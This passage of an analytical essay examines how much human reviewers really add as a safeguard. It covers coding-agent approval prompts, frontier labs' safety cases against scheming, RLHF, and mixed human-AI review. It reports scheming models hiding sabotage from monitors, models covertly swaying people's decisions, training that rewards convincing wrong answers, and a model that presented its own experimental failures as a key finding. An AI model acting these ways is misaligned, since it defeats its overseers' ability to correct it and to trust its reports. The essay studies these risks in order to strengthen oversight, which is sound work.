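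The person knows only two things here that the machine doesn't, what they want and whose files are whose. They can supply that once, at the start, instead of 200 times a day, but it is less clear that they will. Yang and colleagues wrote their rules from the answer key, which no user has. When Yan asked 35 people to set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. A third group saw only the ten actions a model had flagged as doubtful, including all seven overreaching ones, and blocked 54%, no better than the people who had to review every action.

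Restricting what the agent can reach doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A user can run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer with no access to the network or to other files, or give it a login that can read a database but not change it. But setting this up takes work because each new task may need an exception, and users who tire of making exceptions may give the agent too much access.

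The remaining human role is to review the finished work, and AI laboratories rely on this for much of their own code. In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer reported reading and approving every line. Others took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct if it passed its tests, or assuming that an agent with a good plan had followed it. Reviewers also have to reread the code after each correction, because the agent may have changed something else. Reviewing finished work lets people choose when to concentrate, and it works well for actions they can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, but at that rate, 200 actions would include one or two that a reviewer could not undo after finding them.

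Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment doesn't show that this is bad advice. An engineer who sees two approval prompts a week, about a system they run, may read them far more closely than a paid tester reads the fiftieth prompt of the day.

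## Frontier AI developers: safety cases that count on human reviewers

Companies that build the most capable AI models have to decide whether each new one is safe enough to use. Several now publish part of their reasoning in a safety case or a looser risk report, and people have a role in that reasoning at three points. Developers assume their staff would notice if a model working inside the company tried to do serious harm. They train models on people's opinions of which answers are good. Executives decide whether to release the model.

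### The comparison with employees

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case covering Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the company's best models. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It is very hard to prove that a model has no such goals, so they argued that Gemini could not do severe harm inside the company even if it had them:

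1. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company or taking it over.
2. DeepMind will oversee its models at least as closely as its employees.
3. So a scheming model would have to hide its actions as well as the most skilled people could. It would also need situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of what it is and where it is running to act on that knowledge.
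4. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both abilities.
5. So it could not cause severe harm.

In these safety cases, a model's inability to do something is the reason human reviewers are good enough, rather than the reason they are needed, as in most arguments for a final human role. The case depends on a gap between the model and its reviewers, so it weakens if the model improves or the reviewers pay less attention.

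### Six reviewers, one day a week

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument as if DeepMind were relying on it to deploy a model. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read it and wrote down their doubts separately, to avoid swaying one another. They then worked out what system the case covered, looked for reasons to doubt each step, checked the cited evidence, and wrote counter-cases, structured arguments that the conclusion does not follow. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for reasons to believe it.

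DeepMind labelled its evidence about supervised employees "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no worked examples or case studies, only a short paragraph in which DeepMind said oversight had historically been sufficient. They called the comparison an "intuitive analogy".

They also found cases in which ordinary controls had failed. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses in Britain alone estimated at $2 billion or more. In both cases the damage came from a single change that the company had accepted without anyone needing to conceal anything.

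These examples are weaker than they look. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own financial threshold of $1 billion, and Knight's loss was well below it. Both cases were also accidents, while most of DeepMind's argument was about deliberate sabotage. They still count against its main claim that the model could not cause severe harm at all. The French bank Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in passing, is a better counterexample. A junior trader there concealed unauthorised bets that cost the bank €4.9 billion in 2008, and there is no evidence that he was among the world's most skilled deceivers.

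One counter-case concerns the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who reviews a model's work, how quickly reviewers can step in, or who can shut the model down. Models are harder to supervise than employees in some ways, because they work faster, produce more than people can read, and run as many copies that may all make the same mistake. Reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right, as users of coding agents do. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time. If models help write the software that monitors later models, that software is no longer an independent check.

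Phuong and colleagues had listed several of these doubts, including that a company has economic reasons to supervise models less closely than staff, but expected the case to hold in the near future anyway. A doubt that the developer has listed but not answered is still a defeater. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but Barrett and colleagues report no formal reply. The best defence of the company is that it may have meant the case as research. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used it to make a decision, though DeepMind cited it in the public documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers also praised the case as unusually open about its weak points, and companies that publish nothing avoid this kind of criticism.

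### When a safety case expires

DeepMind meant its safety case to cover Gemini's immediate successors for about four months. Barrett and colleagues objected that this limit wasn't based on anything measurable. Planning, situational awareness and a sense of what other people believe all make a model more useful, so DeepMind was working to give its models these abilities, even though its argument depended on the models lacking them. Barrett and colleagues want developers to specify which model versions and uses a case covers, and which test results, incidents or changes would invalidate it.

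Anthropic had already set a limit of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic extended its assessment to future models within a specified scope. Limiting the assessment by scope is better than limiting it by date, because a much stronger model can arrive at any time.

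A safety case that counts on human reviewers also needs to set limits on their workload. If a company's models produce twice as much work and the company hires no more reviewers, each reviewer has half as long per page, even if the models are no more dangerous than before.

### Feedback that trains the model

People also judge a model's answers while it is still in training. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices:

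probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

Developers then train the main model to write answers with high scores.

Suppose raters prefer a convincing wrong answer to the right one 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher, by ln(0.6/0.4) or about 0.4, and the main model then does best by giving that answer every time. Four raters in ten saw through it. If they were reviewing finished work, they would have a catch rate of 40%, which might be well worth having, but in training the majority's mistake becomes the model's habit. (Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which softens the effect.)

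Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that training can reward behaviour that looks good without being good. They point out that newer methods, in which a model does much of the rating, still depend on human judgment. People write the principles that the rating model applies, so a mistake in the principles can affect more answers than a mistake by one rater.

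### Low risk from limited models

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more parts than DeepMind's. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to exist without the company's knowledge. It also argues that safeguards such as automated monitoring, sandboxes and code reviews would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder or already known misalignment. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from severe, unknown misalignment. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

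METR staff reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

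Safety cases that count on human reviewers can credit them for safety that comes from the model being too weak to do much damage. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a model tries to cause a catastrophe, a 1% chance that it is able to, and a 50% chance that people and monitoring fail to stop it. The combined risk is one in 20,000. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to, the risk rises to one in 400. To bring it back down, people and monitoring would have to fail only 1% of the time. The first model's good record is no evidence that they could, because that model hardly tested them. The real problem is probably worse, since a more capable model would also be harder to monitor.

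It is also getting harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. METR still judged, based partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that take several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

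Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. The threshold is much less useful as an early warning if people are still arguing nearly four months later about whether models have crossed it.

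A developer that wants its argument to hold for stronger models therefore needs evidence about its reviewers now. It could plant harmful changes in a model's work, as Anthropic did with its approval prompts, and see whether reviewers catch them. This would not show how reviewers would do against a much more capable model, but a poor result would be a clear reason not to count on them.

### The decision to release

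Company leaders make the final decision on whether to release a model. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the framework OpenAI published in 2025, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. There is a good reason for this, since somebody should have to answer for the release of a dangerous model. It is weaker as a safety measure, because the same leaders are under pressure to keep up with competitors and learn about a model mostly from their staff. Increasingly, they also get information from models. Anthropic's August report, for example, includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. An extra reviewer does no harm, but a company should not count a model as an independent judge of whether models like it are safe.

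Outside reviewers can make up for some of this. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The review improved the argument, but Claude Opus 4.6, the main model it covered, had been on sale since February. The review came too late to be a safeguard for that release, though it may help with the next one.

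Readers also have to take a lot on trust. METR later had extensive access to non-public information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, especially for anyone worried about the pace of AI development, but the redactions prevent other experts from checking how METR interpreted evidence that, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations.

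### How much of the code people still read

Anthropic lists reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, among the measures that can block a harmful action. Traditionally, a colleague reads a pull request before accepting it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it.

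Both the amount of code and the share that AI writes have grown a great deal since. In March 2026 Anthropic said that its engineers were each producing three times as much code as a year earlier and that review had become a bottleneck. Only 16% of pull requests had been getting substantive comments. After Anthropic introduced an AI reviewer, 54% did, although a person still had to approve the change. Unless the code had become much worse, human reviewers must have been leaving most of the problems unmentioned. (Anthropic sells the AI reviewer, so it has an interest in the comparison.)

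Programmers elsewhere also skip checks they think they need. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for a report published in January 2026. Some 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project.

None of these figures measures the share of problems that reviewers catch, and the comments Anthropic counted were mostly about ordinary bugs. A safety case about scheming requires an estimate of how often a reviewer would notice a change meant to do harm, and noticing one is a different and probably harder task.

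### Research judgment

Even if models write the code and other models check it, people still have to decide what is worth doing. Researchers call this judgment, or taste. It includes choosing a question, designing an experiment that could answer it, and recognising which results matter. The safety argument depends partly on models lacking this judgment, because a model without it cannot carry out AI research by itself, which keeps progress slow enough for people to have some chance of following it.

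There is decent evidence that models are still weak at research judgment. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 choose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that need judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

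A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six newer or comparable models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for plans to replace human reviewers with models.

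These weaknesses may not last. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, up from 65% for Fable 5.1 in October, though GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as its predecessor. The two rounds may not be exactly comparable. Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

Mathematics gives a very different impression. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In October Anthropic had published an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, that is faster than most computer scientists had believed possible. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude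 model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

Both results are evidence against the idea that models lack research judgment altogether. They are easier to reconcile with Epoch's findings given how people check the work. The Riemann proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take a person 590 days. Lean checked the steps, so people only had to confirm that the statement it had proved was the Riemann hypothesis. A model working on a problem like this can try many bad ideas, because it can find out which ones fail. By contrast, no program could detect the error when GPT-6 Astra misread its own experiment.

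Much of the research on whether models are safe resembles Epoch's tasks more than the Riemann proof. A researcher who sees a model behave well in a test has to judge whether it would behave well elsewhere, and no program can verify the answer. Human judgment will therefore probably be useful for longer in safety research than in mathematics, but unfortunately its quality is also harder to check there.

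### Combining people and models

The most constructive response is to use both people and models as reviewers instead of asking which are better. This can work if they make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues tested it on 3,957 questions relevant to AI oversight, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers and used the most common answer among three workers as the human answer.

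People answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. But people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. With Sonnet and Google's Gemini, that person would have scored only 74.9%, because the two models tended to fail on the same questions. This is a good reason to keep people alongside AI reviewers even when the people are no more accurate.

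Neither of the obvious ways to combine them worked well in practice. The first was to have a model help people. In one version, Gemini divided each question into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table uses counts calculated from the published percentages to show what would happen if the human answer always replaced Gemini's.

| Reviewers of 1,000 Gemini answers, 366 of them wrong | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
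|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 132 | 142 | 62.5% |
| People with Gemini's help | 80 | 69 | 64.5% |

The help made people more accurate overall but worse at catching Gemini's errors. A company that measured only accuracy would think it had improved its oversight. But if missing an error is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as overturning a right answer, the people without help were the better safeguard, and in safety work the ratio is usually far higher. On a set of detailed plans for unsafe actions, people without help judged 89.7% correctly, compared with 84.9% for those with this kind of help and 81.2% for those who chose from a list of Sonnet's suggested answers.

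The second way was to collect both answers and let a rule choose between them, for example by comparing the person's confidence with the model's. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data and methods. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than using the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

They suggest several improvements. Reviewers could see the evidence a model has gathered without its verdict, or record their own opinion before seeing the model's. Developers should test any such method on questions where the model is confident and wrong, because a rule that refers only low-confidence answers to a person would miss them. They should also compare the result with the model alone or people alone, whichever performs better, and count the reviewers' time.

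The study probably overstates how much people can add at present. Shi and colleagues chose subjects on which models scored below 70%, and stronger models would make fewer errors for people to correct. But the workers were not specialists, and a developer's own engineers might notice more.

Without help, these workers corrected more than a third of the models' errors. Anthropic's testers did far worse with the commands that the company's automatic check had missed. The tasks were very different, but so were the conditions. Shi and colleagues asked three people to answer each question for themselves, instead of having one person click through a long series of prompts. A developer that wants to count its reviewers as a safeguard should find out which of these groups they resemble, and check again for every new model.

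## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Across the nine cases, whether the person stayed had little to do with whether the person was still helping.

| Case | Capacity claimed | Did people supply it? | Have machines acquired it? | Who removed the person? | What replaced the role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and forecasting | Insight and judgment | Yes, for some years after machines won alone | Engines win without it, and forecasting bots are nearly level | Chess players who let engines play alone | The engine |
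| Boeing 737 MAX | Recognising and stopping a fault within seconds | Not reliably | No, but software can limit the fault | Nobody | Pilots stayed, with safer software |
| Driverless cars | Attention and driving skill | Not in Tempe | Largely, where Waymo operates | Developers | Software, with remote staff for cars that can wait |
| Medicine | Clinical judgment | Partly, since doctors accept many wrong suggestions | On written cases | Regulators, for a few narrow tasks | Software that refers difficult cases to doctors |
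| Therapy | Empathy | Yes, for people who can get a therapist | Caring words, but not proven commitment | Users who turned to chatbots | General chatbots |
| Courts and public offices | Judgment and accountability | Sometimes, mainly with evidence the score lacked | Some of the prediction, none of the accountability | The Australian government, in Robodebt | Automatic income averaging |
| Weapons | Judgment over the use of force | Doubtful at 20 seconds per target | Nobody has shown it | Armies facing jamming or fast attacks | Software that steers or fires |
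| Coding agents | Knowing what the user wants | Seldom, in a long series of prompts | For obvious dangers | Users, then Anthropic | An automatic check |
| Frontier AI developers | Noticing sabotage by a model | Nobody has published a test | Unclear | Developers, from most routine monitoring | AI monitors |

Chess players and Waymo seem to have removed the person at about the time the machine could do the job alone. In most of the other cases, some people left too early or stayed too long.

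### Leaving too early and staying too long

Australia's benefits department and Uber each removed people whose work their systems still needed. The department removed the officers who checked income figures, and nobody took over the checks. Uber removed a second employee who might have noticed that the driver was not watching the road.

If the person leaves too early, the safety evidence describes a system that nobody is using any more. Suppose a machine errs 10% of the time, and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors and never overrides a correct output. The error rate with the reviewer is 2%, which is accurate to use in a safety case, but it rises to 10% when the reviewer leaves.

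Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, had the opposite problem. When a person is kept in the role too long, the evidence describes the right system but counts work that nobody is doing. Suppose a machine errs 1% of the time and the safety case assumes that its reviewer catches 90% of the errors. The claimed error rate is then 0.1%. If the reviewer catches only 5%, the true rate is 0.95%, almost ten times the claimed rate.

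This second mistake is harder to notice because a reviewer who catches nothing still turns up and signs, whereas an inspector can see when a reviewer has gone. A long run without accidents then seems to confirm the safety case, although the machine alone produced the good record.

Finding that a reviewer adds nothing also does not show that the machine is ready to work alone. Anthropic's testers caught almost none of the dangerous commands that its automatic check had missed, so removing the testers would reduce safety only slightly. But the check would still miss dangerous commands, which is the problem the testers were supposed to solve.

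### What removes people

A "tool" AI gives advice that a person carries out, while an "agent" AI acts for itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because they don't have to wait for people and because they learn better, since they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. Some researchers had hoped that tools would be nearly as useful as agents and much safer.

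The second reason follows from Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a process can get when one step stays slow. Suppose software takes 60 minutes to do a task and a person takes 5 minutes to review it. Removing the reviewer saves 8% of the time. If better software does the task in one minute, removing the reviewer makes the whole process six times faster. Gwern points out that it may then be worth replacing the person with a machine that is worse in other respects. This explains how people can be replaced too early even when nobody has misjudged the machine.

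Coding agents fit this argument. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a 2026 Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, quotes Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing all of that waiting would make a session five times faster. The gain in finished work is much smaller, perhaps because people run several sessions at once. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Few companies would ignore a gain of that size, although the teams that adopted auto mode may have differed from the others anyway.

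Gwern also cites chess, where by about 2007 human partners were losing games through errors as trivial as clicking the wrong square. The essay's aviation example is weaker. Gwern notes that human error now causes most airline accidents, and doubts that pilots make flying safer overall. But accident statistics leave out the flights that pilots saved, such as the Lion Air flight that landed safely with the same fault the day before the first 737 MAX crash.

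Other cases show that the pressure can be resisted. European airliners still have two pilots, and hospitals have hired more radiologists. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change. A rule works best when it binds every competitor, because an airline can't gain an advantage by dropping a pilot if no airline may do it. An army at war can't be sure that its enemy will follow the same rule.

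Competition can reduce the human role to a formality even where a rule requires it. Careful review takes longer than careless review, so a company that must keep a reviewer can still save money by giving each case less time. The same pressure tends to remove the person too early where there is no rule, and to stop the person from really checking where the rule requires only a signature.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns about what could happen to institutions once they no longer need people. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Officials can object to an order, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI does most of the work,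 every state could become more like an oil state, without any AI seizing power or anyone intending it.

On this view, a reviewer can matter even if she corrects few errors, because an institution that needs thousands of people to carry out a policy depends on their willingness to do it. Robodebt supports this. The need for officers to investigate each case had limited how many people the department could pursue. Software removed that limit, and an officer who objected could no longer slow the scheme down by doing her job properly.

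But the scheme ended because a court case forced the government to concede, so dependence on staff was not the only protection. People are a weak protection when they go along with a bad procedure, as the Israeli officers did by their own account, approving targets in 20 seconds. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that institutions run by people have committed atrocities. They predict something much larger than any of these cases, an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. *Robodebt* and the other cases can't test that prediction because each covers one field over a few years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of this kind for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted.

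### What keeps people in place

Liability is supposed to keep people involved and careful. Andy Masley had questioned the slogan that a computer can never be held accountable, and in a discussion on his blog a reader gave the example of an insurer that wants to deny valid claims. The reader thought a doctor would resist for fear of losing their licence, which an AI doesn't have. Masley replied that governments, markets and public opinion already influence companies whose products fail, even when nobody can trace the fault to one person.

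Cigna's doctors had licences to lose and still signed denials in bulk, which counts against the reader's argument. Liability can also shift from a person to a company. The maker of the diabetic eye test accepts liability for the test's errors, and British law will make companies answer for how their cars drive. Once the company is liable, the doctor or driver is no longer needed to bear the liability.

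Licensing is stronger because it reserves the task itself for licensed professionals. Seven American states ban AI therapy, and those bans won't automatically end if chatbots improve. But a licensing law can't make people see a professional, and many now talk to general chatbots instead.

Public preference for human workers protects fewer jobs than one might expect. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes Simon Friis and James Riley's survey of 2,357 American adults. The researchers asked about AI as it is now, then about an AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations that respondents supported automating rose from 30% to 58%. People objected to automating a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the AI was.

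The line between these groups is less certain than the overall change because each occupation received only about 25 ratings on average. The survey's abstract, reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), gives 23,570 ratings for 940 occupations. Even when people are sincere, what they say may differ from what they do. Therapists are in the protected group, yet many young Americans already ask chatbots for advice when they are upset.

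A more optimistic argument is that oversight will become skilled work. On the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety research, Nina Panickssery argues that people who predict widespread automation underestimate how useful human experts will remain for oversight, auditing, accountability and high-level strategy. Panickssery predicts that companies will realise they need people to keep AI systems on track, and will hire them. A talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?* similarly predicts radically different jobs in which people and AI work together.

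A commenter replied to Panickssery that the problem is that AI may also be better than people at new jobs, perhaps from the day those jobs appear, which would leave people no time to become good at them. The commenter did not consider the loss of old jobs a problem in itself, since most farm jobs disappeared and people found other work.

The cases partly support each side. Waymo has created work for remote staff, as Panickssery would expect, but only about one worker for every 43 cars. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform and that people review about 50. People still have a job there, but AI already does nearly all the reading. Claude Code users did approve commands themselves at first, but a machine took over in less than two years.

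The commenter also made a point that supports Panickssery's argument. An AI with its own goals might do oversight well because good work earns it trust. Its performance would then be poor evidence that it is safe to rely on, so a company might want a human overseer even if that person caught fewer errors.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an analysis of software security, gives a more ordinary reason to want independent human reviewers. A model that tends to write a certain flaw also tends to miss it when checking code, and related models often share the weakness. People usually miss different flaws. But the analysis warns that a person who sees the machine's answer first may adopt its assumptions, so a company has to measure a reviewer's independence instead of assuming it. Independence may remain a reason to keep people after they lose their advantage in skill, but the argument still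 rests on a claim about capability.

### Which claims last

In six of the nine cases, machines have acquired at least part of the capacity that people were supposed to supply, or have managed without it. The economist Daniel Susskind calls this "task encroachment" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do*. He notes that newer economic models use data to find the current limit of what machines can do, rather than assuming a fixed one. Claims about machine capability should also be based on current data and be expected to need revision.

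The discussion of *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post about overseeing AI, includes one capability claim that looks permanent. The claim is that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human values, because those values set the right answer. This is convincing when people judge their own values, but much weaker when a reviewer judges what a stranger wants, since a machine might guess better. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who wrote the post, take seriously the possibility that AI will become good at predicting people's values, which could change how much people need to be involved in training and monitoring.

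Normative arguments last longer than claims about what machines can't do. Someone who thinks a defendant should face a judge who could also stand trial has no reason to change their mind when software gets better at predicting crime. But the rules based on these arguments may not last. Britain relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions in February 2026 without first having to refute the principle behind them.

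A legislature that accepts a normative claim can preserve the role for as long as the law stands, but the claim alone can't keep the role effective. People who want a human decision-maker on principle don't need to know how many errors that person catches, so they may never ask. The employer also has a reason to spend as little as possible on the role. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that laws such as the EU's AI Act assume a competent overseer, although people stay competent by practising tasks that AI is taking over.

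A person may keep the authority to decide while an AI in effect makes the decision. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, an AI agent was secretly assigned to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in government, where politicians would still pass laws but rely on AI to propose, draft and explain them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible end point in which people keep their votes and formal authority but no longer have real power.

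A law can prevent some of this by requiring evidence that the person does the job. The US government tests human airport screeners by adding pictures of bombs to X-rays of real bags. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows, or face sanctions. Neither rule depends on whether a machine could do better.

A legislature can also assign the human role to a point where one decision has a large effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* identifies three functions that should stay with people under current law: deciding what a system is for, answering for what it does, and being able to stop it. None of these requires approving individual actions.

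### What a sound argument must contain

To count a person as a safety measure, a safety case needs four things:

1. It names the capacity the person supplies, precisely enough for someone to test it.
2. It gives the person's catch rate, measured with planted errors.
3. It sets out the conditions under which the claim lapses.
4. It identifies the safeguard that then takes over.

"Judgment" fails the first requirement because nobody could design a test for it. The European study of single-pilot flying did much better because it specified how quickly a second pilot notices that a colleague is incapacitated. An engineer can try to build a machine that notices as quickly.

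Companies most often skip the second requirement. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in America's food-aid programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, and also tests rates of 60% and 100%. With AI and ordinary review combined, 24 jurisdictions meet the error target at 60% and 27 at 100%. Testing several rates is sensible when nobody has measured the real one, but real reviewers could correct fewer than 60%. Anthropic's testers did far worse than that, though on a harder task, since nobody had flagged the dangerous commands for them.

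Airport screening shows that planting errors is practical. In *Covert Testing*, the US Transportation Security Administration describes a collection of tens of thousands of images. It updates the collection with new intelligence and uses it to decide what training its officers need. The results are harder for outsiders to judge. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, withheld screeners' scores from a report because some of the data were sensitive or classified and some might be unreliable.

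Pistillo and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for AI developers. They found that outsiders had tested the companies' AI monitors with planted failures, but that nobody had published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. They suggest planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. This matters because reviewers can only catch what reaches them, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out about public services. If a fifth of all errors never reach a reviewer who catches 80% of the rest, the reviewer catches only 64% of all errors.

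Planted errors still overstate how well reviewers do if the reviewers suspect a test. They also keep reviewers alert, so a good catch rate may fall once a company stops planting them. As a useful second check, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording the defects that people find after a review, how serious they were and how long they went unnoticed. This check uses real errors, but it misses any that nobody finds.

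The claim that human review makes a system safer can stop being true for two opposite reasons, and a safety case should treat them differently. If the reviewer's catch rate falls, the system needs more protection. If the machine's error rate falls so low that review does more harm than good, the reviewer can be removed. The claim also depends on someone acting on a catch in time to stop the harm. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

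The safeguard that takes over must not depend on the same person. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At Anthropic's usual rate of 50 reviews a week, reviewing them all would take almost two years. The company could presumably work faster, but a safety case should not depend on how much faster. A rule that automatically stops the agents when too many flags are waiting would work no matter how tired the reviewers were.

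### Worked example: an engineer who approves commands

Suppose a company lets a coding agent work on its customer order database and argues that this is safe because an engineer approves every risky command. To meet the four requirements, the company could claim the following instead.

| Requirement | The company's claim |
|---|---|
| Capacity | The engineer knows which data colleagues still need, which the automatic check cannot see |
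| Catch rate | The engineer refuses at least 60 of 100 planted commands that would damage such data and that the check has approved |
| Lapse | The latest result falls below 60, the engineer gets more than 20 prompts a day, or the company changes the model |
| Safeguard | The agent loses permission to change the live database and works on a copy |

If 60 of 100 planted commands were caught, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 69%, so the company could reasonably claim to catch about half. At one planted command a day, one engineer would need 100 working days to complete the test. Ten engineers could finish in two weeks, but the result would be their average, so one who approves everything might go unnoticed.

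Anthropic's published experiment can't supply this number. Its testers saw obviously dangerous commands in projects that were not their own, so they couldn't use the knowledge the company is relying on. The poor result is a good reason to doubt the engineer, but the company still has to run its own test.

It should also address whether approving commands is the best use of the engineer's knowledge. In the outside test by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's check approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, or 8% once somebody had written down the user's limits. The table applies those rates to a hypothetical case in which the agent proposes ten commands a month that would damage colleagues' data.

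| Arrangement | Harmful commands carried out per month |
|---|---|
| Check alone | 5.4 |
| Check, then an engineer who catches 5% | 5.1 |
| Check, then an engineer who catches 60% | 2.2 |
| Check with the engineer's limits written down, no approval | 0.8 |

The engineer does more good by writing the limits down once than by carefully reading every prompt. The last row is optimistic, though, because a real engineer would forget some limits.

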